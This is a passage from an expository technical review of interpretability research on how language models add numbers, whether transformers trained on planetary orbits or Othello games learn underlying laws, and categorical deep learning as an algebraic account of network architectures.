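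For 36 + 59, the graph has two main paths. One estimates the rough size of the sum, using features that respond to adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 and activate a feature for sums near 92. The other finds the last digit, using a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9, which activates a feature for sums that end in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. Neither path carries a 1, because the rough estimate already puts the answer in the nineties.

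When the team suppressed the features for a final digit of 6, the model answered 98, as though it had added 9 to 9 and kept the tens digit. When they suppressed the features for a final 9, it answered 91, whereas adding 6 to 6 would have given 92. The paths therefore affect the answer, but the model does not simply swap one digit for another.

The feature for 6 + 9 is also active outside plain arithmetic. In one citation, it helped the model predict that volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, founded in 1960, appeared in 1995 (1959 + 36). Replacing this feature with the one for 9 + 9 changed the prediction to 1998.

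Lindsey and colleagues do not say what percentage of the model's addition these paths explain. They report that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and that even in the successful cases the graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The result is good evidence that the two paths exist, but not that they account for all of the model's addition.

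### The same circuit at different levels of detail

Nikankin and colleagues concluded that GPT-J and Pythia add using a collection of heuristics, while Kantamneni and Tegmark concluded that the same models use an algorithm. Much of the disagreement is about the level of detail. Nikankin and colleagues would call a unit that responds to sums ending in 5 a heuristic. Kantamneni and Tegmark would describe it as a wave with period 10, and in Claude it would belong to the last-digit path. Likewise, units that respond to a range of sums, such as the nineties, correspond to slow waves and to Claude's path for rough size. Zhou and colleagues found a similar division in 2024. *Close enough?* (2026) summarises their work as showing that slow waves approximate the size of the answer and fast waves handle the modular part.

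A network can implement an algorithm even if each of its units follows only a partial rule. Someone who labelled units one at a time in the small networks that add modulo a prime would also find a bag of heuristics.

A unit that responds only to a particular sum also needs an earlier stage to combine the two numbers, such as the features for particular pairs of digits in Claude. Suppose a unit adds a contribution from each number and is active when the total is positive. If it is active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, it must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, because these two pairs contain the same four contributions and so have the same combined total. It therefore can't pick out the sum 5 directly from the two numbers. This means the rules can't all be independent and unordered, at least in networks such as GPT-J with simple units of this kind.

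There is still a substantive conflict, because Nikankin and colleagues' patterns include remainders after division by 3, 7, 11 and 13, which circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 would not naturally produce. But their list covers all four arithmetic operations, so these patterns may matter little for addition.

### One algorithm or many heuristics

To count as using one algorithm, a network should compute the same intermediate values, such as a last digit and an approximate size, for every pair of numbers and always combine them in the same way. The algorithm can include memorised facts, just as schoolchildren memorise the sums of single digits before they learn to carry, but the table of sums must be complete. A network that has a feature for 6 + 9 but none for 7 + 8, and uses other rules for 7 + 8, has a collection of heuristics.

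Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that Llama answered correctly with 50 that it got wrong. On average, the wrong ones had more units whose rules matched the problem, but those units gave slightly less total support to the right answer. Llama's errors therefore don't cluster where few rules apply, as they would if its collection of rules had gaps. This looks more like a noisy procedure, although unreliable rules would have the same effect.

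The type of error could also distinguish the two-path method from carrying. If the rough estimate for 36 + 59 were 89 instead of 92, the nearest number ending in 5 would be 85, which is also the result of forgetting to carry. But 31 + 42 involves no carry, so an answer of 63 or 83 instead of 73 could come from a bad estimate but not from a forgotten carry.

The evidence favours a common procedure at a coarse level, in which the network works out size and last digit in parallel and then combines them. The procedure's parts are numerous, overlapping and individually unreliable, so "heuristics" is a fair name for most of them. It is unclear whether the procedure extends to all numbers. GPT-J's main linear component jumps at 100, which suggests that the model represents three-digit numbers differently.

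### Newer studies

The three original studies used networks released between 2021 and 2024. Several groups studied the question again in 2026, though often with networks from the same families.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, asked Llama 3.1 questions such as which month comes six months after August. The network adds 8 and 6 to get 14, using waves with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, and then converts 14 to February. This is good evidence for a general addition procedure, because the network uses it even though the problem has a more specialised solution, which is to add on a clock with twelve positions. The network also arranges the months in a circle, which shows that a network can represent things in a circle without using that circle to add them.

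The philosophical paper *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) discusses such a circuit in the same network. The numbers 4, 9, 14 and 19 share one position on a circle with period 5 but have different positions on a circle with period 20. The paper treats the circuit as a general algorithm made up of several computations, each ambiguous on its own, and argues that this generality is a reason to trust the network on unseen sums.

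*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) compared sums written in symbols, in Python code and as word problems. In three Llama 3 networks with 1 to 8 billion parameters, a small set of units was important in all three formats, and these units tended to follow the same kinds of pattern in each. When a network failed in one format, copying the activations of these units from a successful run in another corrected over 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction. However, the repairs are weaker evidence of a general mechanism than the shared units are, because the units are in layers where the answer is already readable, and the copying may just have transferred the answer.

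Adding longer numbers requires something closer to carrying. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B, a network with about 4 billion parameters, add three ten-digit numbers. The network writes the answer from left to right, so it must estimate the carry into each column before writing the digits to the right. The paper defines a "carry potential".

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …,

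where r₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ the sum in the column after that, and so on. Rounding Φ down gives the correct carry. For the tens digit of 36 + 59, r₁ is 15 and Φ is 1.5, so the carry is 1 and the digit is 3 + 5 + 1 = 9.

Wen and colleagues propose that the network estimates Φ with some noise and then rounds the estimate. If Φ is 0.98, a little noise can push the estimate past 1 and make the digit one too high. Most of the network's errors were off by one, and they occurred in the pattern the proposal predicts. If the proposal is right, the errors come from a single step, the rounding, as they would in an algorithm. The researchers also found that activations in the last layer vary smoothly with Φ, but this alone does not show that the network rounds its estimate.

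The newest network in any of these studies is Qwen3-4B, from 2025, so the studies provide no direct evidence about how the frontier models of 2026 add.

### Explaining a sum and doing one

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it got 95 when adding 36 and 59. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, "carried the 1", and then added 3, 5 and 1. The researchers traced the answer again in this longer conversation and found the same features as before, which computed a rough estimate and the last digit on separate paths. The model's explanation gave a correct method for adding the numbers, but it did not describe what the traced features had done.

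The proposed explanation is that the model learned separately to add and to explain addition. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and most people who explain addition describe carrying. It learned to add through whatever weight changes improved its predictions. A network can therefore state a general algorithm, which would work for numbers of any length, while using a different method to answer.

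Even if the model did carry the 1, saying so would not show that it has access to its own workings, because it might only be repeating the textbook explanation from its training text. For this reason, *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) requires a causal connection between the internal process and the report. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) also requires the report to be accurate, and excludes reports that a model could produce just by reading its own output.

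Training might narrow the gap. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) investigates whether models can learn to describe their internal mechanisms faithfully. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) reports that faithful self-reports lagged far behind task performance during training, then appeared abruptly.

A model that writes out its steps before answering can read the earlier steps as it produces the later ones. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) divides written solutions to 101 sums of four- and six-digit numbers into 5,598 short pieces. Of these, 405 record a digit and any new carry, and 195 add a carry from an earlier column. The carry is a written intermediate value in these solutions, even if the model has no such value when it adds two small numbers in one step. Researchers can test whether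 the model uses a written carry by changing it and checking whether the next digit changes.

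## Transformers trained on planetary orbits and Othello games

A network that adds well may have a good procedure, but a theory of addition would help it with little else. A subject where a few laws answer many different questions makes it easier to test whether prediction can produce a theory in the scientist's sense. Planetary motion is the classic case, because astronomers could predict the planets' positions long before anyone knew the laws behind them.

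### Kepler's ellipses and Newton's laws

In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves along an ellipse with the sun at one focus, and moves faster when closer to the sun. Anyone who has observed part of an orbit can fit an ellipse to the observations and predict the planet's position years ahead. But the ellipse doesn't explain why the planet follows it, and it can't be used to predict tides or the motion of falling stones.

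Newton's law of gravitation gives the force between two bodies as F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Dividing by the planet's mass gives its acceleration towards the sun, GM/r², where M is the sun's mass. If **r** is the planet's position measured from the sun, then over a short time step Δt

**r**(t+Δt) ≈ 2**r**(t) − **r**(t−Δt) − (Δt)² · GM**r**(t)/r³.

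The first two terms repeat the planet's last step, which is how it would move if no force acted. The third term adds the sun's pull. Repeating this calculation traces out one of Kepler's ellipses, but the same laws also give the forces and apply to things that aren't planets.

### A network that predicts orbits

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems, each with up to ten planets. The network received only positions, recorded every week or every six months. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a token, so the network predicted the next position much as a language model predicts the next word.

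The network's predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in planets' positions in solar systems it had not been trained on. Its squared error when predicting one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that each planet stays where it is. Judged by its outputs, the network is close to being a model of Newton's laws, just as a network that adds hours correctly is a model of the group axioms. But a network that fits ellipses to the orbits would predict just as well, so accuracy can't show whether this network contains the laws.

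### The inductive bias probe

Vafa and colleagues therefore tested what the network learns next, using an inductive bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to favor some answers over others when a few examples leave many open. Someone who thinks in terms of Newton's laws will favor functions of masses, positions and velocities. The probe examines the network's answers on new tasks, whereas Morrison's criterion is how fast the network learns them.

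The probe requires a proposed world model, with φ standing for its map from inputs to states. One of the test problems is a walk along a line of five positions, which starts at position 1. Each move is right, left or stay. Take four walks:

- A: right, stay;
- B: stay, right;
- C: right, right;
- D: right, right, stay.

A and B end at position 2, while C and D end at position 3. The researchers flip a coin for each position to choose one label, 0 or 1, for all the walks that end there. They fine-tune a copy of the network on some of the labelled walks, which means training it further to predict the labels, and record its predictions for other walks. They repeat this for 100 datasets of 100 examples each, with new coin flips and a fresh copy of the network each time.

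If m(x) is a fine-tuned copy's prediction for input x, the two measures are

- respecting state: the probability that m(x) = m(x′) when φ(x) = φ(x′);
- distinguishing state: the probability that m(x) ≠ m(x′) when φ(x) ≠ φ(x′).

Suppose A, B, C and D are not among the training examples. The table compares three ways a network might extend the labels to them.

| The network labels walks by | A and B agree, C and D agree | A or B differs from C or D |
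|---|---|---|
| Final position | 100% | 50% |
| Last move | 50% | 25% |
| Nothing (same label for all) | 100% | 0% |

The ideal value in the last column is 50%, because the coin flips for two different positions agree half the time. Vafa and colleagues rescale both measures so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Both measures are necessary because a network that gives every input the same label respects state perfectly without distinguishing between different states.

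On the five-position walk, the pretrained transformer scored 0.48 for respecting state and 0.68 for distinguishing it. An LSTM, an older design that updates a running memory after each token, scored 0.78 and 0.92. Both networks had learned to make only legal moves.

Orbital states are continuous, so two predictions are rarely identical. The researchers instead measured the distance between the predictions for two inputs, averaged over 100 fine-tuned copies, and compared it with the distance for an "oracle", a simple learner that receives the true masses, positions and velocities. The transformer's results were largely unrelated to the oracle's. It often gave similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

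### Forces after fine-tuning

In a more concrete test, the researchers fine-tuned the network to output the force on each planet. For our solar system, they provided the true force vectors at 1% of the points, and the network predicted the rest poorly. An oracle that simply averaged the two most similar known states did well.

They next fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the force in about 10,000 systems. Then they used symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that fits some data, on five samples of its predictions, which they called galaxies. Each sample produced a different law.

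| Sample | Force law recovered (up to a constant factor) |
|---|---|
| Galaxy 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| Galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| Galaxy 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Galaxy 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Galaxy 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

Three of these formulas don't even contain the distance. The same search on the oracle's predictions gave Newton's law every time.

It is safer to conclude that the network's force predictions follow no simple law at all. Vafa and colleagues go further than their evidence when they conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. Each galaxy was a random sample of 1,000 points from the same test set, and one fine-tuned network made all the predictions, so there was no reason for the law to differ between samples. A search for short formulas also tends to give erratic results when no short formula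 fits.

The strength test also requires information that the orbits barely contain. The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, but that mass has almost no effect on the planet's path around a much heavier star, and the simulation left out the pull of the planets on one another. The oracle received the masses. The researchers partly made up for this by adding two labelled points from every test system to the training data. The test on our own solar system avoids the problem because they rescaled the forces in each orbit to a maximum of one. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where the motion depends on both masses, and the recovered law was still wrong (m₁ divided by the exponential of r).

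They tried a smaller version of the test on three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's position at 450 points in time and the strength of the force at ten of those points, with no hint that the ten values were forces. Most of their estimates for the remaining points were poor, although all three could presumably have stated Newton's law if asked. Newer models may well do better.

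### Three changes to the transformer

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Kepler to Newton* that the failure comes from how the researchers set up the transformer. Liu's team made three changes, each adding an inductive bias, and trained networks on a simpler problem with one planet and a sun of fixed mass.

The first bias is spatial smoothness. The network that Vafa and colleagues trained starts with an unrelated random vector for each bin, so it has to learn from the data which bins are neighbours. Liu and colleagues tried to recover each bin's coordinate from its vector in the trained network, using a linear formula. The fit had an R² of 0.86, where 1 is perfect, and a circular orbit came out as a blurred cloud of points. A law based on distance is hard to learn when distances are this unreliable.

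In small experiments with sine waves, the quality of the map followed the formula

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · V^1.33 / D^1.15,

where V is the number of bins and D the number of training tokens. Doubling the number of bins therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. A simpler solution is to drop the bins and give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers.

Vafa and colleagues had tried ordinary numbers and found that bins worked better, probably because of accumulating errors. When a network predicts many steps ahead, it uses its own earlier predictions as inputs, and small errors accumulate until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies away. The second bias, stability, addresses this problem. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to cope with slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of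 noise, ordinary numbers gave better predictions than bins for every amount of training data they tried.

These two changes were not enough to produce a good representation of forces. The third bias is temporal locality: the next position depends only on the recent past. In Newton's mechanics, the last two positions determine the next one if the sun's mass is known, as the step formula shows. Liu and colleagues therefore varied the context length, the number of past positions the network can use, and tested how well linear probes fitted to its activations could recover the force or the dimensions and orientation of the ellipse.

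| Context length | Fit for the force (R²) | Fit for the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Networks with long contexts thus seem to fit an ellipse to the whole path, as Kepler did, while networks with very short contexts calculate a force. Networks with medium-length contexts gave results between these two.

The networks with longer contexts also predicted better, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Training for accurate prediction therefore did not favour Newton's solution, and the researchers had to impose it by restricting the architecture. Categorical deep learning also describes inductive bias that comes from the architecture.

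### Whether the two studies measure the same thing

The two papers tested different things. Liu and colleagues say the earlier result showed that the network's internal representations failed to encode the gravitational law, but the force test of Vafa and colleagues measured predictions after fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues used linear probes on networks they did not fine-tune. They did not run the inductive bias probe on their two-position network, so nobody knows whether it would pass. It might do well at predicting force vectors, since a linear probe can already recover them from its activations.

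A good fit for the force is also less surprising than it looks. Rearranging the step formula gives the acceleration as

(**r**(t+Δt) − 2**r**(t) + **r**(t−Δt)) / (Δt)².

A linear probe can do this subtraction if the activations contain the two input positions and an accurate prediction of the next one. The probe could then find the components of the force in a network that never computed the force as a separate step. This doesn't explain why the force's strength is also fit well, since it is not a linear function of the positions. But a network given only two positions needs something like the formula's third term to predict a curved path, so the short context nearly builds in the result.

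Liu and colleagues also kept the sun's mass fixed. If it had varied, as it did in the earlier study, the network would have needed at least three positions, rather than two, to determine how strongly the sun pulls. With the mass fixed, their results show that a transformer can represent the force in one simple setting, but not that it represents a law relating force to mass.

Reading activations and fine-tuning can give opposite results on the same network. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) repeats the test on our solar system and reports that fine-tuning itself destroys the physics the network had learned. For Jupiter, the fine-tuned network's predictions had a correlation of about −0.9 with the true values, as if the sun pushed the planet away. A probe that left the network unchanged had correlations above 0.85 on most planets but had problems with Venus and Uranus. For Uranus,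 the typical error was about 70% even though the correlation was around 0.8.

If this holds up, the poor force predictions after fine-tuning are weaker evidence that the original network lacked the relevant information. They are still evidence against its having a theory it could apply to new tasks, at least with this method of fine-tuning.

### Board states in Othello networks

Similar questions arose earlier about the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. All the trapped discs then change colour. The game starts with four discs on the board, so it has at most 60 moves.

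In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. The network received only the names of the squares played, such as C5, and no information about the board or the rules. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorising games can't explain this result, because the rate was still only 0.02% for a second network trained without any games that began with one of the four legal first moves.

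The researchers then trained non-linear probes to read each square's state (black, white or empty) from the activations. The best probes were wrong on 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% for probes on an untrained network. The researchers also changed the activations until the probe reported a different colour on one square. The network's predictions then mostly matched the legal moves on the altered board, averaging 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the change. This worked even for boards that no legal game can reach.

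*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that the representation is linear if one labels the discs "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, instead of black and white. Linear probes then classified 99.6% of squares correctly at the best layer, compared with about 75% for the black-and-white labels. Adding a single vector at each layer was enough to change a disc's owner, with an average of 0.10 errors. The objections to powerful alignment maps have less force here because the maps are linear and the edits work on unfamiliar boards.

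Later work extended the finding to other networks. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe works even on a single-layer transformer. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) tested larger families of language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and also supports the claim that such networks learn the board.

### Many local rules

An eight-layer transformer can't find the board state of a 60-move game in a single pass with the obvious algorithm, which is to replay the game one move at a time and turn over the trapped discs after each move. Each board depends on the previous one, and the network has only eight layers in which to compute them in sequence, so it has to find the board in some other way.

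Part of the answer seems to be that many units apply rules of thumb. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a unit, identified in earlier work, that marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's when the opponent has just played A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. This rule ignores the colours of the discs, so it is sometimes wrong, and later layers correct the error. The unit doesn't apply the rule to other rows.

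Units in later layers detect patterns that make a move legal. There are 1,036 such patterns on the whole board, and researchers found units in three layers that recognise about three-quarters of them almost perfectly. Singh and colleagues searched for such units automatically by fitting each one with a decision tree, a series of at most four yes-or-no questions about the board and the last move. In the sixth of the network's eight layers, the trees described 913 of the 2,048 units well (an R² above 0.7). Replacing these units with their trees kept the network's accuracy high, while removing the units made it much worse.

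The researchers also switched off the units for one pattern at a time. On the outer squares of the board, this reduced the probability of the relevant move to less than 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions with that pattern. When a different pattern made the same move legal, the probability fell that far in only 0.8% of positions. The units are therefore fairly specific, but in most positions the network can still find the move without them. Singh and colleagues also point to circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to the next, which compact rules don't describe.

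Late in the game, the network may predict legal moves without first working out the whole board. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about move 30, the correct legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board. When few squares are empty, most of them are legal moves, so the network may not need the exact colours of the pieces. However, editing the network's representation of the board still changed its predictions in this phase.

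The evidence for local rules is stronger in Othello than in arithmetic, where units that also follow partial rules may together carry out a single procedure. The Othello rules are tied to particular squares, and there is a good reason the network couldn't use the obvious algorithm.

### A bias towards legal moves

When Vafa and colleagues applied their probe to Othello, pretraining on games did not help. Their pretrained transformer scored 0.70 for respecting the board and 0.62 for distinguishing boards. A transformer with random starting weights, fine-tuned on the same small tasks, scored 0.71 and 0.84.

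To see what the pretrained network uses instead, they separated pairs of different boards into those with the same legal moves and those with different ones. The score for distinguishing boards was 0.46 when the legal moves were the same and 0.63 when they differed. Boards with the same legal moves were harder to tell apart in all five architectures they tested. They also fine-tuned a network to output the whole board, and many of its boards were wrong but had exactly the same legal moves as the correct ones.

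This makes sense because the network was pretrained to predict the next move. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) traces the bias to the part of the training signal that comes directly from the next token, which strengthens features that affect the legal moves. It attributes the rest of the board representation to pre-caching, where the network computes information now for later predictions, and to circuits that serve several purposes.

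But a network can represent the board and still score low on the probe. The probe gives each board a random label, so two boards that differ by one disc may need opposite labels. A network that represents the board square by square will treat them as similar, which is sensible for most real tasks but lowers its score on this one.

Pretraining helped a great deal on more natural tasks. It raised accuracy from 75% to 96% at saying which colour had more discs, and from 86% to 97% at comparing the top and bottom halves of the board. The network's knowledge of the board is evidently useful for new tasks, even though the network gives extra weight to whatever affects the next move.

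### A board is not a rule

The rules of Othello can be written as two functions. One takes a board and a move and returns the next board, and the other takes a board and returns the legal moves. A probe that reads the board after each move shows that the network has tracked the first function's outputs for the games it was given, but not how it computed them. A program with a separate instruction for every square would pass the same test as a program with one instruction for capturing discs along any line.

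The editing experiments also show that later layers compute legal moves from the represented board, even if no legal game could reach that board. A complete list of the 1,036 patterns would also give the legal moves for such boards. The list and the general rule always give the same answers on a standard board, and differ only when something changes. On a 10 × 10 board, for example, the rule still applies, but the list has no entries for the new squares.

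The same distinction applies to planets. A probe that reads the force at each moment recovers a quantity that changes along the orbit, whereas Newton's law relates that quantity to the masses and the distance. To show that a network has learned this relation, researchers would have to change one of the quantities in it, such as the sun's mass, and check whether the network's answers change as the law predicts.

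For Othello, researchers could change the rules. If a network had one component for capturing discs, it should quickly learn a version in which only diagonal lines count, because training would need to change only that component. If it had hundreds of units for particular patterns, training would have to change many of them separately. *MetaOthello* (2026) provides transformers for such a comparison, some trained on single variants of the game and others on mixtures.

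## Categorical deep learning: architectures as algebras

Liu and colleagues got a transformer to represent force by letting it use only a planet's last two positions. This limit was part of the architecture, the fixed plan of layers and connections, so it held for any weights, trained or untrained. Designers build many biases into networks this way, mostly by trial and error. In a 2024 position paper, Gavranović and colleagues propose categorical deep learning, a general mathematical account of such biases.

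The paper's title describes categorical deep learning as "an Algebraic Theory of All Architectures". According to a footnote, this means a "theory of all architectures" that happens to be algebraic. "Algebraic theory" is also Lawvere's technical term for a category of operations, but the paper doesn't claim that every network comes from such a category.

### Constraints and code

A designer can start from a property the network must have, for example that shifting a photograph never changes whether the network finds a cat in it. The designer can instead start from the network's operations and write them in a software library such as PyTorch or JAX, which checks that the arrays fit together and computes the gradients. Gavranović and colleagues think that both approaches work well separately but that nobody has joined them properly. Stating a property doesn't tell the designer how to program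 a network that has it, and for all but the simplest programs it is hard to work out from the code which properties the network will have.

The most successful attempt to start from properties is geometric deep learning, which describes them with groups. Write g·x for the result of applying a group element g to an input x. A function f is equivariant if

f(g·x) = g·f(x)

for every g and x, so that transforming the input and then applying f gives the same result as applying f and then transforming the output. It is invariant if f(g·x) = f(x). The label "cat" should be invariant when the picture shifts, while a drawn outline of the cat should be equivariant and shift along with it.

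The designer chooses a group and solves the equation for the layer. If the group consists of shifts of a grid and the layer is linear, the solutions are exactly the convolutional layers that many image networks use. Equivariance under reordering the nodes of a graph covers most graph neural networks and self-attention, the operation at the centre of transformers. Software exists for solving the equation for reorderings and for the rotations, reflections and shifts of three-dimensional space, but nobody knows a practical solution for many other cases.

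### Operations that lose information

Every element of a group has an inverse, so a group can only describe reversible changes. Many steps in ordinary programs are irreversible. Petar Veličković, who co-wrote the paper, gave the example of shortest paths in a December 2025 interview, Machine Learning Street Talk's *Making deep learning perform real algorithms with Category Theory*. If the road from A to B is 2 km long, the road from B to C is 3 km and a direct road from A to C is 9 km, the shortest distances from A are 2 km to B and 5 km to C. These distances would be the same if the direct road were 10 km long, so nobody can recover its length from them.

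In his talk *Categorical Deep Learning*, Gavranović (2024) lists other things that geometric deep learning can't handle, including recursion, automaton transitions and programs that read from or write to memory.

Veličković described how he and Andrew Dudzik relaxed the definition of a group to that of a category in two stages. They first dropped the requirement that every element have an inverse, which leaves a monoid, a set with an associative operation and a neutral element. They then dropped the requirement that any two elements can be composed, because in a program the output of one function has to be the right type of input for the next.

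### Monads and their algebras

An endofunctor is a functor from a category to itself. Any group G gives an endofunctor on sets that takes each set X to G × X, the set of pairs (g, x). We can read such a pair as an unexecuted instruction to apply g to x. The endofunctor turns a function f from X to Y into the function that takes (g, x) to (g, f(x)).

A monad is an endofunctor M together with two natural transformations, η from X to M(X) and μ from M(M(X)) to M(X). In the group case, η adds an instruction to do nothing and μ merges two instructions into one:

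- η(x) = (e, x), where e is the neutral element;
- μ(g, (h, x)) = (gh, x).

A monad's laws also require that adding a trivial instruction and then merging it changes nothing, and that three nested instructions merge into the same one whichever pair is merged first. For G × X, these laws hold because e is the identity element and the group operation is associative. The laws don't require inverses, so G could be any monoid.

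An algebra for the monad specifies how to carry out the instructions. It consists of an object A, called the carrier, and a map a from M(A) to A, called the structure map. The map must send (e, x) to x, and it must give the same result whether two instructions are merged first or performed one after the other. In the group case these conditions are e·x = x and (gh)·x = g·(h·x), the usual definition of a group action on a set.

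A two-pixel image and the group with two elements, the identity e and s, give a simple example. One algebra for the group's monad has pairs of brightness values as its carrier, and s swaps the two values, so (s, (3, 7)) goes to (7, 3). In another algebra for the same monad, s turns (3, 7) into (−3, −7), and in a third, s leaves every pair unchanged. The monad fixes how group elements combine, and each algebra specifies how they act on particular data.

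A homomorphism from an algebra (A, a) to an algebra (B, b) is an arrow f from A to B with

f ∘ a = b ∘ M(f).

The left side sends a pair (g, x) to f(g·x), and the right side sends it to g·f(x). So the equivariant functions are exactly the homomorphisms between algebras of the group's monad, and the invariant functions are those for which the group leaves every element of B fixed. The two clock dials are both algebras for the monad of the 24-hour group, and the conversion from 24-hour to 12-hour time, which takes 21:00 to 9, is a homomorphism between them.

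This is only a translation, and Gavranović himself called it "in many ways, a trivial step". The translation is useful because the definition of a homomorphism does not involve groups, so one can replace them with other monads.

### Swapping two pixels

A linear layer on the two-pixel image has four weights. Call the rows of its matrix (a, b) and (c, d), so that it takes (x, y) to (ax + by, cx + dy). Suppose the layer has to be equivariant under the swap. Swapping first and then applying the layer gives

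(ay + bx, cy + dx),

and applying the layer and then swapping gives

(cx + dy, ax + by).

These can agree for every x and y only if c = b and d = a. The matrix therefore has rows (a, b) and (b, a), and training adjusts only two weights. With a = 2 and b = 1, the image (3, 7) becomes (13, 17) and the swapped image (7, 3) becomes (17, 13). Swapping the inputs also swaps the outputs for any other values of a and b. Replacing negative outputs with zero does the same thing to both pixels, so a stack of such layers is still equivariant.

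For three pixels in a ring, a linear layer that is equivariant under shifts must have a weight matrix with rows (a, b, c), (c, a, b) and (b, c, a), which makes it a convolution. With 1,000 pixels, equivariance reduces the number of weights from a million to a thousand.

If we require invariance instead, the equations give b = a and d = c, and the layer outputs a(x + y) and c(x + y). (The paper says that the two outputs must then be equal, but this looks like a slip, since a and c can differ.)

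An operation that loses information can constrain a layer in the same way. Let z be the operation that sets the second pixel to zero. It has no inverse, but doing it twice is the same as doing it once, so e and z form a monoid. A linear layer that is equivariant under z must have b = 0 and c = 0, so each output pixel depends only on the input pixel in the same position.

### Folds over lists and trees

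Some structures in computer science require only an endofunctor, not a full monad. An algebra for an endofunctor F is an object X with a map from F(X) to X, and the map need not satisfy any laws.

One endofunctor takes a set X to 1 + A × X, where 1 is a set with one element and + means "either one or the other". An algebra for it is a set X with a starting element r₀ and a function r₁ that takes an element of A and an element of X and returns an element of X. The lists of elements of A form such an algebra, where r₀ is the empty list and r₁ adds an element to the front of a list.

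A homomorphism f from lists to another algebra must satisfy

- f(empty list) = r₀;
- f(h attached to t) = r₁(h, f(t)).

Programmers call such a function a fold. To compute the parity of a list of zeros and ones, let X be the set {0, 1}, where 0 means an even number of ones so far and 1 means an odd number. Let r₀ be 0, and let r₁(h, s) be 0 if h and s are equal and 1 if they differ. For the list 1, 0, 1, the fold starts from the far end:

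1. The empty list gives 0.
2. The last 1 gives r₁(1, 0) = 1.
3. The 0 gives r₁(0, 1) = 1.
4. The first 1 gives r₁(1, 1) = 0, so the number of ones is even.

Once r₀ and r₁ are fixed, the two equations determine exactly one homomorphism from lists to X, and it gives an answer for lists of every length. The equations also express a generalised form of equivariance, because attaching a 1 to the front of any list always reverses the computed parity. Attaching an element is not a symmetry, since attaching more elements never restores the original list.

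Trees work the same way, with the endofunctor that takes X to A + X². A tree is either a leaf with a label from A or a node that joins two smaller trees. A fold over trees needs one function for leaves and another that combines the results for two subtrees. If leaves return their labels and nodes add, folding the tree that joins (2, 3) with 4 first adds 2 and 3 to get 5, then adds 4 to get 9. Recursive neural networks, which build a representation of a sentence from its grammatical parts, have this structure.

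### Automata as coalgebras

Reversing the structure map gives a coalgebra, a map from X to F(X). An algebra builds something up from parts, whereas a coalgebra takes a state and produces an observation and a next state. Coalgebras suit processes that need not stop, such as operating systems.

A Mealy machine is an automaton that reads an input at each step, gives an output and moves to a new state. Its endofunctor takes X to the set of functions from I to O × X, where I is the set of inputs and O the set of outputs. For example, a machine that outputs the parity of its inputs so far has states 0 and 1. Given inputs 1, 0, 1, it outputs 1, 1, 0.

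Homomorphisms into the set of all possible behaviours are called unfolds, and they are also tightly constrained. Gavranović and colleagues give the example of a linear map that turns a single number into an infinite stream of outputs. The map could have a separate weight for every position in the stream. If it must be an unfold, two numbers determine all of these weights, one for the output (v) and one for the next state (w). The weights are then v, wv, w²v, w³v and so on.

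In his survey *Towards a Categorical Foundation of Deep Learning*, Crescenzi (2024) points out that coalgebras describe a system as an outside observer would, with no access to its internal state. He considers this an advantage for machine learning because the internal states of networks are so hard to interpret. But it is a limitation for someone who wants to know which algorithm a network runs, because two machines that always give the same outputs unfold to the same behaviour, even if one stores a parity and the other stores a count of ones and checks whether the count is even.

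### Parameters and weight tying

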